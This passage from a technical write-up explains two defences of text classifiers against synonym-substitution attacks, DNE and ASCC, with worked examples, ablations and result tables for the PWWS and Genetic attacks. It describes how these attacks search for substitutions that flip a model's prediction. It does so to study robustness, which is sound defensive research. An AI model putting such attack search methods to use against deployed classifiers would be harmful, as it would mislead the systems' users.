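$$q_j = \beta_j\, \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} \cdot (v_j - z).$$

A synonym gains weight if moving towards it makes the correct label less probable. Because of the factor $\beta_j$, a word's weight barely changes if it starts near zero in the random draw. The search can therefore readily use only the synonyms that start with enough weight, and these vary with fresh draws over 20 passes through the training data.

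### A worked example with one word and three synonyms

Take a text that consists of the word "expensive" and has the correct label "negative". The defender lists "costly", "pricey" and "overpriced" as synonyms. To keep the example small, it has two coordinates and no two-hop neighbours, and all its numbers are invented. At a point $z = (z_1, z_2)$, the classifier's score for "negative" minus its score for "positive" is

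$$s(z) = 1 + 0.5\, z_1 - z_2, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ for each word, suppose the four gamma draws are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2. They sum to 2, so the weights are 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The virtual word is at

$$z = 0.4\,(0,0) + 0.2\,(2,0) + 0.3\,(0,2) + 0.1\,(2,1) = (0.6,\ 0.7).$$

There $s = 0.6$ and $p = 0.65$, so the classifier still predicts the right label. The table shows one normalised step with $\epsilon = 1$.

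| Word | Vector | $s$ at the word | Weight drawn | $q_j$ | $q_j / \lVert q \rVert$ | Weight after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| expensive | $(0,0)$ | 1 | 0.40 | 0.057 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| costly | $(2,0)$ | 2 | 0.20 | 0.099 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| pricey | $(0,2)$ | −1 | 0.30 | −0.170 | −0.83 | 0.57 |
| overpriced | $(2,1)$ | 1 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The log-weight of "pricey" rises by 0.83, which multiplies its weight by $e^{0.83}$, from 0.30 to 0.69. The same update shrinks the other three weights, and dividing by the new total of 1.21 brings "pricey" to 0.57. The virtual word moves to about $(0.36, 1.22)$, where $s = -0.04$ and $p = 0.49$. The classifier now misclassifies this point, which goes into the training data with the label "negative".

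Zhou and colleagues use a step size of 10 and three steps. If the norm is taken over the weights of one word, a step of 10 in this example would put more than 99.99% of the weight on "pricey", making the virtual word almost identical to a real one. If the norm is taken over all the words of a text, the step is spread across them. In a review of 255 words, the average Zhou and colleagues give for IMDB, each word would move by only $10/\sqrt{255} \approx 0.63$ if the gradients were equally large. It is unclear which norm they mean, because they apply the formula to every vector of weights, which suggests the first, but call the step size small, which suggests the second.

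### How training moves all the synonyms together

DNE adds the virtual sentences from every search step to the training data, including those on the way to the hardest one. Training should raise the probability that $f$ classifies a random virtual sentence correctly. This probability depends on hard labels, which have no useful gradient, so Zhou and colleagues substitute the softmax probability $p(\tilde x, y)$ and apply Jensen's inequality:

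$$\log \mathbb{E}\,[\,p(\tilde x, y)\,] \ \geq\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,\log p(\tilde x, y)\,].$$

The right-hand side is the negative of the ordinary cross-entropy loss, averaged over virtual sentences. If two virtual sentences have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the left side is $\log 0.7 = -0.36$ and the right side is $-0.40$. Minimising the usual loss therefore raises a lower bound on the approximate objective, and a single badly classified virtual sentence can have a large effect on that loss.

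Zhou and colleagues claim too much when they write that minimising the error at the worst points can "guarantee with high probability" that the model is robust throughout the hull. Three gradient steps can miss the worst point, and a low loss on training texts does not bound the error on new ones. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that DNE provides no certified lower bound.

The training step also changes the embeddings themselves. Since $z$ is a weighted average, the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to each word's vector is

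$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_j} = \beta_j\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z}.$$

Every word in the mixture gets a gradient in the same direction, with a size proportional to the word's weight. After the adversarial step in the example, plain gradient descent would move "pricey" 2.3 times as far as "expensive" and 5.6 times as far as "costly", all towards the side where the classifier predicts "negative". Zhou and colleagues describe the whole hull as shifting together, which is exact only when the weights are equal. When they are unequal, the most harmful synonym moves furthest, which is what the defender wants.

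Adversarial training with real substitutions updates only the word vector of the synonym that appears in the altered text. Zhou and colleagues argue that this distorts the synonyms' relative positions and makes training slower and less stable. They suggest it may also be why earlier certified defences kept their word vectors fixed, which meant the vectors were not adapted to the task.

### Combining the sixteen predictions

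At prediction time, DNE draws 16 variants of the text and averages their softmax probabilities with unequal weights. A variant with top label $y$ gets the weight

$$w = \sum_{c \neq y} \big( p(\hat x, y) - p(\hat x, c) \big)^r, \qquad r = 3.$$

With two labels, a variant with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has a weight of $0.8^3 = 0.512$, while one with 0.6 and 0.4 has a weight of only $0.2^3 = 0.008$. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on one variant and 0.35 on four others. The plain average is 0.46, which leads to the wrong label, but the weighted average is 0.80. One confident wrong prediction can likewise outweigh four hesitant correct ones, so the weighting helps only if confident predictions are more often right.

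The formula comes from image classification. In *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search* (2019), Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues assumed that an attack pushes an image away from natural images. They looked up the image's nearest neighbours in a very large database, classified those instead, and combined the predictions. Their weighting also used a power of 3. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), this weighting gave a more robust defence than equal weights or weights based on entropy. DNE uses synonyms instead of neighbouring images, and an attacker's word is only one of the words mixed into each variant.

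### What the component tests show

Zhou and colleagues removed the components of DNE one at a time from a CNN and measured accuracy on the IMDB validation set. They ran the Genetic attack with and without its language-model filter, which removes 65% of the candidate replacements on average. With all components, accuracy was 86.2% on clean text, 81.4% under PWWS, 79.4% under the filtered Genetic attack and 75.4% under the unfiltered one. The table gives the change in percentage points for each removal, and its last column gives the remaining accuracy.

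| Component removed | Clean | PWWS | Genetic, filtered | Genetic, unfiltered | Accuracy left, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop expansion | −0.1 | −14.2 | −24.0 | −45.0 | 30.4% |
| Adversarial search | +1.6 | −7.8 | −19.8 | −34.6 | 40.8% |
| Joint updates | 0.0 | −4.2 | −9.0 | −12.8 | 62.6% |
| Ensemble ($k = 1$) | −0.4 | −1.8 | −7.0 | −9.4 | 66.0% |

The settings behind these figures are uncertain. The published version gives $\alpha = 1.0$ and 0.5 for all its main experiments, but the complete method's four accuracies match a run with $\alpha = 0.1$ for direct synonyms and two-hop neighbours at a tenth of the direct synonyms' expected weight. The preprint of Zhou and colleagues lists those values for IMDB and has the same component results, so the published version probably reused the preprint's results. The results also come from only one type of network and one dataset.

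Without the expansion, accuracy on attacked text falls by 45.0 points, which is consistent with the mismatch between training and prediction. On unaltered text, $g$ samples from $C(x_i)$, which the model has trained on with or without the expansion, and accuracy hardly changes. On attacked text, $g$ samples around the replacement, whose neighbours may fall outside $C(x_i)$. This mismatch arises because DNE samples at prediction time, so the test doesn't show that a defence without such sampling would need two-hop neighbours. It also doesn't separate the effect of the mismatch from the benefit of training on more words.

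Without the adversarial search, the model trains only on random mixtures, which seldom hit a harmful combination. If five positions in a review each have nine possible words, and the prediction flips only when a particular word appears at all five, a random choice of words has a 1 in $9^5 = 59{,}049$ chance of hitting that combination. The Genetic attack searches for such combinations by recombining its more successful texts, which may explain why the model loses 34.6 points against it when the adversarial search is removed from training, and 7.8 against the greedy PWWS.

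Under the unfiltered Genetic attack, the search and the expansion partly protect the same texts. Removing both lowers accuracy by 58.4 points to 17.0%, while the losses from removing each separately add up to 79.6 points. Under PWWS, removing both lowers accuracy by 32.8 points to 48.6%, more than the 22.0 points that the separate losses add up to, so against this weaker attack each component makes up for some of the other's absence.

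To test whether the mixtures themselves matter, Zhou and colleagues also started the adversarial search from a single randomly chosen word of the expanded set instead of a mixture. Accuracy was 75.8% under PWWS and 54.6% under the Genetic attack, 5.6 and 20.8 points below the complete method. Mixtures with equal parameters for direct and two-hop synonyms did about as well as the complete method under attack, with 79.8% and 78.2%, but clean accuracy was somewhat lower. Mixing thus seems to matter more for robustness than the exact weights. However, a search over log-weights cannot move away from a corner, because every $q_j$ is zero there. Unless Zhou and colleagues changed the search or started it just inside the corner, the single-word variant removed the search as well as the mixing.

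The ensemble accounts for 9.4 points under the unfiltered Genetic attack and 1.8 under PWWS. With $k = 1$ the classifier still samples one variant at random, so an attacker who sends many queries may get a wrong label by chance. If an altered text had a 0.1% chance of a wrong label on each query, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 independent queries would be 63%. Averaging 16 variants makes such errors rarer. This may be why the ensemble helps more against the Genetic attack, which sends many queries.

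To remove the joint updates, Zhou and colleagues kept the same search but wrote the point it found as $v(x_i) + \Delta$, with $\Delta$ as a fixed shift. The network receives the same point either way, but the gradient now reaches only the original word's vector. The 12.8 points lost must therefore come from how training changes the embeddings, which makes this the cleanest of the four comparisons. Zhou and colleagues call joint updating the crucial property of DNE, but in their results it contributes much less than the expansion or the search. The joint update changes only words in the expanded set, so this part of DNE's protection depends directly on the defender's list.

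## Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination, step by step

ASCC comes from *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*. Like DNE, it trains on the convex hull of a word and its synonyms, but it does not use random sampling or an ensemble. For each training text, it searches the hulls for one harmful mixture per word, and a penalty pushes each mixture towards a single real word. It uses only a word's direct synonyms.

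### Softmax weights instead of projection

As in DNE, the search replaces a word's vector with a weighted average $\hat v = \sum_j w_j v_j$ of the $T$ vectors in its synonym set. (The weights $w_j$ play the part that $\beta_j$ played in DNE. In ASCC, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the strengths of two terms in the loss.)

An ordinary gradient step on the weights could make some of them negative or change their sum, and the point would leave the hull. Projected gradient descent, the classical remedy, moves the point back to the nearest place in the hull after every step. Dong and colleagues avoid it because it would require recomputing the hull's corners each time training changes the embeddings. Instead, they search over unrestricted numbers $\hat w_j$ and turn them into weights with the softmax function, as DNE does.

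Softmax is convenient here but not necessary, since standard algorithms can project weights back to nonnegative values that sum to 1 without finding the corners of the hull. Softmax also never gives a weight of exactly zero, so the search can get arbitrarily close to a real word but can't reach one.

### Ten steps of Adam

The search for harmful weights uses Adam, an optimiser often used to train neural networks. For each $\hat w_j$, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. The step size therefore depends mostly on the learning rate, and much less on how steep the loss is. Dong and colleagues run ten steps with a learning rate of 10 and a weight decay of 0.00002, which pulls the $\hat w_j$ slightly towards zero.

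A learning rate of 10 is large for numbers that go into a softmax. Unless a gradient is extremely small, Adam's first step moves each $\hat w_j$ up or down by about 10. If the weights start out equal, a synonym that moves up then has $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times the weight of one that moves down. For example, if four of nine words move up, each has a weight of about 25% after one step, and the other five have almost none. The gradient for $\hat w_j$ contains the factor $w_j$, as in DNE, so the weights of these five words are unlikely to grow again, and the remaining steps mainly shift weight among the other four.

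ASCC searches over all the words of a text at once. For an IMDB review of 208 words, the average length reported by Li and colleagues, it would adjust up to $208 \times 9 = 1{,}872$ numbers. Adam scales each number separately, so the length of the review hardly affects the size of a step.

Dong and colleagues compared this search with training on random combinations of synonyms. Under the Genetic attack, ASCC was 46.0 points more accurate on IMDB and 7.8 points more accurate on SNLI, where the texts are short and have far fewer versions.

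### The entropy penalty

To keep the mixtures close to real words, ASCC penalises the entropy of the weights,

$$\mathcal{H}(w) = -\sum_{j=1}^{T} w_j \log w_j,$$

which is zero when one word has all the weight and largest, at $\log T$, when all the words have equal weight. For nine words the maximum is 2.20. What Dong and colleagues want is a small number of nonzero weights, but a count has no useful gradient, and entropy is a smooth substitute for it.

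The search subtracts $\alpha$ times the average entropy over the $L$ words of the text. The effect on one word's numbers is

$$-\frac{\alpha}{L}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{H}}{\partial \hat w_j} = \frac{\alpha}{L}\; w_j \left( \log w_j + \mathcal{H}(w) \right).$$

The penalty raises a word's weight if $w_j > e^{-\mathcal{H}(w)}$ and lowers it if $w_j$ is below this threshold. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.28 and the threshold is 0.28, so the penalty raises the first two weights and lowers the others. If the weights are all equal, the penalty's gradient is zero. The penalty can therefore only increase existing differences between the weights, and the classification loss determines which synonym gets ahead.

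Because the penalty is averaged over all the words, each word contributes little in a long text. At $\alpha = 10$ and 208 words, an even mixture of a word and its eight synonyms at one position adds only $10/208 \times 2.20 \approx 0.11$. If every word in the review had eight synonyms and an even mixture, the total would be 22. The search can therefore use mixtures at a few important positions, but seldom throughout a text. Scaling the penalty this way is sensible, since each word usually has less influence on the prediction in a longer text.

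### The full objective

With $\theta$ for the weights of the classifier and $\phi$ for the word embeddings, ASCC solves

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\hat w}\ -\log p(y \mid v(x)) \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathcal{H}(w_i) \;+\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big( p(\cdot \mid v(x)) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid \hat v(x)) \big) \right],$$

where $v(x)$ holds the vectors of the original text and $\hat v(x)$ the mixtures. Dong and colleagues set $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 4$.

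The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss on the original text. It doesn't depend on $\hat w$, so it doesn't affect the search. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the classifier gives the same probabilities for the original and the mixed text, and grows as those probabilities become more different. For instance, if the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 95% on the original text and 5% on the mixture, the divergence is 2.65 and the term adds 10.6 to the objective.

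The search therefore looks for the mixture that changes the prediction most, whether or not the original prediction was right. If the classifier is wrong about the original text, the search may find a mixture that it classifies correctly, and the last term then trains the classifier to keep the two predictions alike. Only the first term contains the true label and corrects the mistake. DNE instead uses the true label to search for a mixture that makes the correct answer less probable.

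### A worked example with one word and three synonyms

Take again the one-word text "expensive", with the correct label "negative" and the synonyms "costly", "pricey" and "overpriced". The vectors are the same as in the DNE example: $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(2,1)$. The classifier is different. Its score for "negative" minus its score for "positive" is now

$$s(z) = 3\,|z_1 - 1| - z_2, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

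A network with a few hidden units can compute this function. All four words have positive scores (3, 3, 1 and 2), so the classifier classifies them all correctly. But the score dips around $z_1 = 1$, where there is no word. These numbers are also invented.

With a weight of 0.25 on each word, the mixed vector is

$$0.25\,(0,0) + 0.25\,(2,0) + 0.25\,(0,2) + 0.25\,(2,1) = (1,\ 0.75),$$

and the entropy is $\log 4 = 1.39$. With 0.97 on "pricey" and 0.01 on each of the others, the vector is $(0.04,\ 1.95)$ and the entropy is $-0.97 \log 0.97 - 3 \times 0.01 \log 0.01 = 0.17$. The last three columns of the table give the part of the objective that the search can change, $4\,\mathrm{KL} - \alpha \mathcal{H}$, for three values of $\alpha$.

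| Mixture | Vector | $p$ | Entropy | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 5$ | $\alpha = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of each word | $(1,\ 0.75)$ | 0.32 | 1.39 | 3.64 | −3.29 | −10.22 |
| Half "pricey", half "overpriced" | $(1,\ 1.5)$ | 0.18 | 0.69 | **5.76** | **2.29** | −1.17 |
| 97% "pricey", 1% of each other word | $(0.04,\ 1.95)$ | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.74 | −0.10 | −0.93 |
| "pricey" alone | $(0,\ 2)$ | 0.73 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.68 | **0.68** |

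Without the penalty, the objective is highest for the half-and-half mixture, which the classifier gets wrong but which no attacker can type. It is still highest there at $\alpha = 5$. At $\alpha = 10$ the best choice is "pricey" alone, the listed word that lowers the probability of the correct label most. (Softmax can only approach this last row, and ten coarse steps may miss the best point altogether.)

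The penalty matters here only because the score is nonlinear between the words. If the scores were linear in the word vectors, as in the DNE example, the divergence would always be largest at a corner of the hull, and the search would gain nothing by using a mixture. A deep network has many more places where a mixture can produce a larger divergence than any of its words.

### The update of classifier and embeddings

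Once the search ends, ASCC holds the mixture weights fixed and takes one Adam step on $\theta$ and $\phi$ to reduce the objective. The entropy has no gradient with respect to either, so it only affects which adversary the model trains on. For the CNN and LSTM on IMDB, Dong and colleagues use batches of 64 reviews and a learning rate of 0.005. Training on a GeForce GTX 1080, a consumer graphics card, took about 1.5 hours for the CNN and 2 hours for the LSTM. The SNLI models took 12 to 15 hours.

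As in DNE, the gradient reaches every synonym in the mixture in proportion to its weight. Dong and colleagues conclude that training takes all the substitutions into account at once, whereas ball-based training moves only the original word's vector. But the entropy penalty concentrates the weights on a few words. In the example, the gradient for "pricey" is 97 times as large as the one for "costly", so a single update moves mostly the original word and its most harmful synonym. The other synonyms get their updates when they are the most harmful choice in another text or later in training.

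### What the penalty adds to robustness

To measure the effect of the penalty, Dong and colleagues trained models with four values of $\alpha$. They used a CNN for IMDB. For SNLI, they used a bag-of-words model, which adds up the word vectors of each sentence. Both attacks used the defender's synonym list, but only the Genetic attack had a language-model filter. The table gives accuracies in percent.

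| $\alpha$ | IMDB, clean | IMDB, Genetic | IMDB, PWWS | SNLI, clean | SNLI, Genetic | SNLI, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.6 | 75.1 | 61.6 | 76.7 | 73.4 | 73.7 |
| 5 | 81.9 | 76.8 | 71.7 | 77.4 | 75.1 | 74.0 |
| 10 | 82.2 | 78.2 | 75.7 | 77.8 | 76.3 | 75.1 |
| 15 | 81.2 | 76.1 | 78.3 | 76.7 | 73.7 | 73.3 |

On IMDB, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 10 increases accuracy under PWWS by 14.1 points but accuracy under the Genetic attack by only 3.1. The filter may explain part of the difference. PWWS could use every word on the list, including those that fit the sentence badly, so it benefits more from any listed word that training has covered poorly because it favoured mixtures. Even without the penalty, the model withstands the Genetic attack on 75.1% of the reviews, which suggests that most of its robustness to that attack comes from the search inside the hull.

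Clean accuracy also rises, by 1.6 points on IMDB and 1.1 on SNLI. This fits the argument for a small region.

According to Dong and colleagues, the search at $\alpha = 15$ focuses so much on sparsity that it no longer finds strong adversaries. All three SNLI columns fit this explanation. On IMDB, clean accuracy falls by 1.0 point and accuracy under the Genetic attack by 2.1, but accuracy under PWWS rises by another 2.6, which weaker training adversaries would not explain. Some of these small changes may be due to chance. The main IMDB tests used 1,000 reviews, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 points at 76% accuracy. The main results also list a clean accuracy of 81.7% and a PWWS accuracy of 76.2% for what seems to be the same CNN as in the $\alpha = 10$ row. The gain of 14.1 points is far too large to be due to chance.

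Dong and colleagues also plotted 300 adversaries for the word "actually" from IMDB reviews. Without the penalty the points are scattered, and with $\alpha = 10$ they lie close to real substitutes. But the plot is a two-dimensional projection, and the average entropy of the weights would have been better evidence.

The best $\alpha$ might be different for an attacker who uses another synonym list. When all the words are equally far apart, an even mixture of the listed vectors is closer to an unlisted synonym than any listed word is, and the penalty moves training away from such mixtures. The ablation can't show whether this reduces robustness, because both attacks used only listed words.

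### Robust word vectors in an ordinary model

In another experiment, Dong and colleagues froze the embeddings from an ASCC-trained model and trained a new classifier on them without adversarial examples. For comparison, they did the same with GloVe vectors and with vectors from a rival defence, a word-level version of HotFlip, which uses the gradient to estimate which real substitution would do most harm. Each cell gives percentage accuracy on clean text and then under the Genetic attack.

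| Dataset and model | GloVe | HotFlip vectors | ASCC vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, LSTM | 88.5 / 7.9 | 85.3 / 65.6 | 84.1 / 73.4 |
| IMDB, CNN | 86.4 / 8.6 | 83.1 / 44.7 | 84.2 / 72.0 |
| SNLI, bag of words | 80.1 / 35.8 | 79.3 / 62.1 | 77.9 / 69.6 |
| SNLI, decomposable attention | 82.6 / 41.8 | 78.7 / 62.8 | 77.8 / 72.1 |

With ASCC's vectors, the ordinary LSTM classified 73.4% of the attacked reviews correctly, compared with 7.9% for GloVe. An LSTM with the complete defence reached 79.0%. The vectors alone provided 65.5 of the 71.1 points between the GloVe model and the full defence, but lowered clean accuracy by 4.4 points. Zhou and colleagues removed DNE's joint updates but kept the rest of adversarial training, so their test doesn't measure how much protection the vectors alone could provide.

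The vectors also work in a different kind of network. A CNN with vectors from an LSTM kept 71.9% accuracy under attack, almost the same as with vectors from a CNN, but its clean accuracy fell from 84.2% to 78.5%. On SNLI, a bag-of-words model with vectors from the decomposable attention model, which compares the two sentences word by word, reached 70.5% under attack and 77.2% on clean text.

This is probably because training moves listed synonyms closer together, at least in the directions that matter for the task, so swapping them changes little in any network that uses the vectors. Dong and colleagues also tried the extreme version, giving all linked words the same vector, and both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack were 71.3% on IMDB. By comparison, ASCC's frozen vectors make the LSTM slightly more robust and raise its clean accuracy by 12.8 points, because they can still separate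 words that are connected only through a long chain of synonyms.

If the protection lies in the vectors, it also depends on which words moved together during training. The Genetic attack in this experiment used the defender's synonym list, so the results show that the protection carries over to another architecture, but not that it extends to synonyms outside the list.

### How ASCC differs from DNE

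DNE starts from a random mixture, takes three search steps, and trains on the points from every step, while ASCC takes ten steps and trains only on the final point. Dong and colleagues point out that a DNE mixture may start out sparse and lose its sparsity during the search, whereas ASCC's sparsity penalty applies throughout. How often this happens depends on DNE's step size, since a large enough step would put almost all the weight on one word. DNE also trains on synonyms of synonyms and combines 16 predictions for each text. ASCC classifies each text once, using the vectors of the words it contains, so Li and colleagues list DNE as an ensemble method and ASCC as a non-ensemble method. When an attack substitutes an unlisted word, DNE may benefit from mixing in synonyms that are familiar from training, but ASCC uses only the word's own vector.

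## The authors' own tests, with one shared synonym set

DNE and ASCC became known through experiments in which the attacker could use only words from the defender's own synonym list. Jia and colleagues introduced this setting in 2019 to test box-based training, taking both the training region and the attacker's replacements from the counter-fitted neighbours of Alzantot and colleagues. The code from Jia and colleagues, *certified word sub*, includes a file of these neighbours. Zhou and colleagues adopted the setting for DNE in 2020, and Dong and colleagues for ASCC in 2021.

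| | DNE | ASCC |
|---|---|---|
| Models for IMDB | bag of words, CNN, LSTM | CNN, LSTM, BERT |
| Models for AG News | bag of words, CNN, LSTM | none |
| Models for SNLI | bag of words, decomposable attention, BERT | bag of words, decomposable attention |
| Texts attacked | 1,000 per dataset | 1,000 for IMDB, all 9,824 for SNLI |
| Attacks | PWWS, Genetic with and without the language-model filter | PWWS, Genetic with the filter (two models also without it) |

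Dong and colleagues copied the earlier setting closely. Their Genetic attack runs for 40 rounds, twice as many as the original. On SNLI, the attacker may change only the second sentence of each pair.

### Results for DNE

The 2020 preprint by Zhou and colleagues compares DNE with three other defences. The first adds adversarial examples to the training data, and the second is the box-based training of Jia and colleagues. The third, a baseline that Zhou and colleagues designed, replaces every word with a randomly chosen synonym during training and again at prediction time, when it combines 16 predictions, as DNE does. Each table cell gives percentage accuracy on clean text, then under the unfiltered Genetic attack.

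| Dataset and model | Undefended | Adversarial examples | Box | Random synonyms | DNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 89.9 / 0.4 | 86.4 / 77.2 | 79.6 / 66.9 | 89.7 / 9.2 | 86.6 / 77.2 |
| IMDB, CNN | 90.2 / 2.0 | 87.0 / 72.0 | 79.6 / 70.9 | 88.9 / 13.3 | 87.9 / 76.5 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 89.8 / 0.0 | 85.6 / 32.0 | 76.8 / 64.3 | 89.7 / 8.1 | 88.2 / 77.2 |
| AG News, bag of words | 89.4 / 17.2 | 88.8 / 82.5 | 87.4 / 81.3 | 89.0 / 51.3 | 87.8 / 85.9 |
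| AG News, CNN | 89.0 / 12.1 | 88.4 / 75.3 | 87.8 / 82.7 | 88.7 / 51.7 | 87.3 / 85.2 |
| AG News, LSTM | 92.5 / 9.8 | 92.4 / 78.8 | 84.0 / 77.9 | 92.1 / 51.9 | 91.9 / 89.5 |
| SNLI, bag of words | 80.4 / 6.6 | 80.4 / 59.5 | 79.3 / 71.0 | 79.0 / 27.8 | 79.8 / 71.5 |
| SNLI, decomposable attention | 81.9 / 6.7 | 81.9 / 65.2 | 77.3 / 70.5 | 80.3 / 30.6 | 80.2 / 74.6 |
| SNLI, BERT | 90.5 / 19.9 | 89.4 / 58.2 | – | 89.9 / 27.0 | 89.3 / 61.6 |

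DNE raised the LSTM's accuracy on attacked IMDB reviews from 0% to 77.2%, while lowering its accuracy on clean text by only 1.6 points. Under the PWWS attack, DNE raised accuracy from 0.2% to 82.3%.

DNE's lead over training on adversarial examples depends heavily on the network. On IMDB, it is 45.2 points for the LSTM and 4.5 for the CNN, and the two defences tie for the bag-of-words model. The lead is 3.4 points for BERT on SNLI. With 1,000 test texts, each of these accuracies has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the BERT result is weak evidence that DNE is better.

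On AG News, the LSTM with DNE lost 2.4 points under attack, compared with 11.0 on IMDB. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to text length, since an attacker can replace far more words in a film review than in a short news item.

Random synonym replacement did slightly better than DNE in one case, with 72.7% against 71.7% for BERT on SNLI under PWWS, but a one-point difference could easily be chance. Under the Genetic attack, random replacement fell to 27.0%. Even with the language-model filter it reached only 42.7%, worse than BERT with no defence (56.7%). One possible reason is that the defence itself inserts badly fitting synonyms, which the filter prevents the attacker from doing. The Genetic attack also makes many queries, so an unlucky draw of synonyms is more likely.

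Several of these numbers changed in the version that Zhou and colleagues published in 2021. On IMDB, the LSTM with DNE now reached 82.8% accuracy under the unfiltered Genetic attack and 87.5% on clean text. The CNN gained 1.3 points under attack, but its accuracy on clean text fell from 87.9% to 84.4%. The new Dirichlet settings probably explain much of these changes. In the preprint's comparison of settings on IMDB, the new values lowered clean accuracy from 86.2% to 81.6% and raised accuracy under the unfiltered Genetic attack from 75.4% to 78.2%.

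Parts of the published text don't match its revised table. The text still states that DNE beats training on adversarial examples on clean IMDB reviews, but in the revised table this is true only of the LSTM. The text also gives 8.1% for the LSTM with random synonyms under the Genetic attack, while the table gives 35.5%.

### Results for ASCC

Dong and colleagues compared ASCC with box-based training, with the word-level version of HotFlip, and with training that uses a norm-bounded ball around each word. For the ball, they tried radii from 0.1 to 1 and kept the best result. Each cell shows percentage accuracy under the filtered Genetic attack, then under PWWS.

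| Training | IMDB, LSTM | IMDB, CNN | SNLI, bag of words | SNLI, decomposable attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1.0 / 0.2 | 7.0 / 11.3 | 28.8 / 15.4 | 30.2 / 9.0 |
| Ball | 20.1 / 11.7 | 36.7 / 46.2 | 35.0 / 16.7 | 33.1 / 15.4 |
| HotFlip | 72.5 / 66.7 | 51.2 / 74.1 | 65.6 / 57.2 | 66.7 / 58.6 |
| Box | 64.7 / 59.6 | 75.0 / 69.5 | 75.0 / 72.1 | 73.7 / 67.9 |
| ASCC | 79.0 / 77.1 | 78.2 / 76.2 | 76.3 / 75.1 | 74.5 / 72.8 |

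ASCC scored highest in every column. Its lead was clearest for the LSTM, where it beat box-based training by 14.3 points under the Genetic attack and 17.5 under PWWS, and HotFlip by 6.5 and 10.4 points respectively. For the CNN, it led the next best defence by only 3.2 and 2.1 points. On SNLI, its lead was 1.3 and 0.8 points under the Genetic attack, and somewhat more under PWWS. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* calls the margins significant across all architectures, which overstates the SNLI results under the Genetic attack.

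When the language-model filter was removed, the LSTM's accuracy on IMDB under the Genetic attack fell slightly, from 79.0% to 76.7%. The bag-of-words model's accuracy on SNLI fell from 76.3% to 72.8%. ASCC therefore depended little on the filter to exclude awkward replacements.

ASCC raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB under the Genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 92.2% to 77.5%. With ASCC, the much smaller LSTM was more accurate than BERT both on clean text (82.5%) and under attack (79.0%). The method can be applied to BERT, but in this test it removed BERT's advantage over an older network.

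Neither group tested the other's method. Their accuracies under the filtered Genetic attack are close. With an LSTM on IMDB, DNE reaches 80.5% and ASCC 79.0%. With a bag-of-words model on SNLI, DNE reaches 75.3% and ASCC 76.3%. If the clean accuracies also hold for the attacked samples, the attack succeeded on 8.7% of the IMDB reviews that DNE had classified correctly and 4.2% of those that ASCC had, though ASCC had classified fewer correctly before the attack.

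### Whether PWWS used the same list

The testers replaced PWWS's original WordNet synonyms with the set used by the defense. Otherwise, the attack and defense would have used different synonym sets in half of these experiments.

For ASCC, the answer is clear, because Dong and colleagues describe a single substitution set for all their experiments.

Zhou and colleagues never name the synonym list that PWWS uses, but several of their remarks suggest a shared one. In their preprint, they write that the filter shortens the Genetic attack's list of candidates, "unlike PWWS", and they give unfiltered results for a fair comparison. This makes most sense if both attacks start from the same candidates. In the published version, they describe the random-synonym baseline as training on "the synonym set used by the adversaries". They also say that in a later experiment, with TextFooler, the defenders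 do not know how the attackers generate synonyms, which implies that the defenders do know in the main experiments.

The DNE preprint and the ASCC paper both report 76.8% clean accuracy for the box-trained LSTM on IMDB and 64.7% under the filtered Genetic attack. The paper by Jia and colleagues also reports the 64.7% figure, so both groups probably reused its results or its models. Yet under PWWS the same defence scores 72.2% in the DNE preprint and 59.6% in the ASCC paper, which leaves some doubt about the PWWS results. The ASCC paper also reports lower accuracy under PWWS for the box-trained CNN and for both box-trained SNLI models.

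A gap of 12.6 points is about six times what sampling error would produce, so the two versions of PWWS evidently differed in strength. The cause could be a different synonym list, a different limit on the number of changes, or another detail of the code. It is still more likely that DNE used the shared list. Either way, DNE's 82.3% and ASCC's 77.1% under PWWS do not show that DNE is more robust than ASCC.

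### What a fixed list can show

Defending against an attack is difficult even when its synonym list is known. An LSTM trained with the random-synonym baseline, which used the attacker's own list, classified only 8.1% of attacked reviews correctly, against 77.2% with DNE (35.5% and 82.8% in the published version). Since both defences had the same list, the difference must come from how they used it. Jia and colleagues had found a similar gap when they added four randomly altered copies of each text to the training data. Their LSTM reached 33.0% accuracy under the filtered Genetic attack, compared with 64.7% for box-based training.

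Keeping the list fixed also makes the comparison between the hull and the box cleaner. If Dong and colleagues had built a better list for ASCC, it would have been unclear whether the list or the training region caused the gain. They therefore used the established list and left building a better one to future work.

The comparison with norm-bounded training is less even, because that method uses no synonym list while the others train with the same list as the attacker. Its 20.1% with the LSTM shows how much training with the attacker's list helps. If the attacker used a list that none of the methods had trained with, the others would lose this advantage, and the ranking could change.

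### What it leaves open

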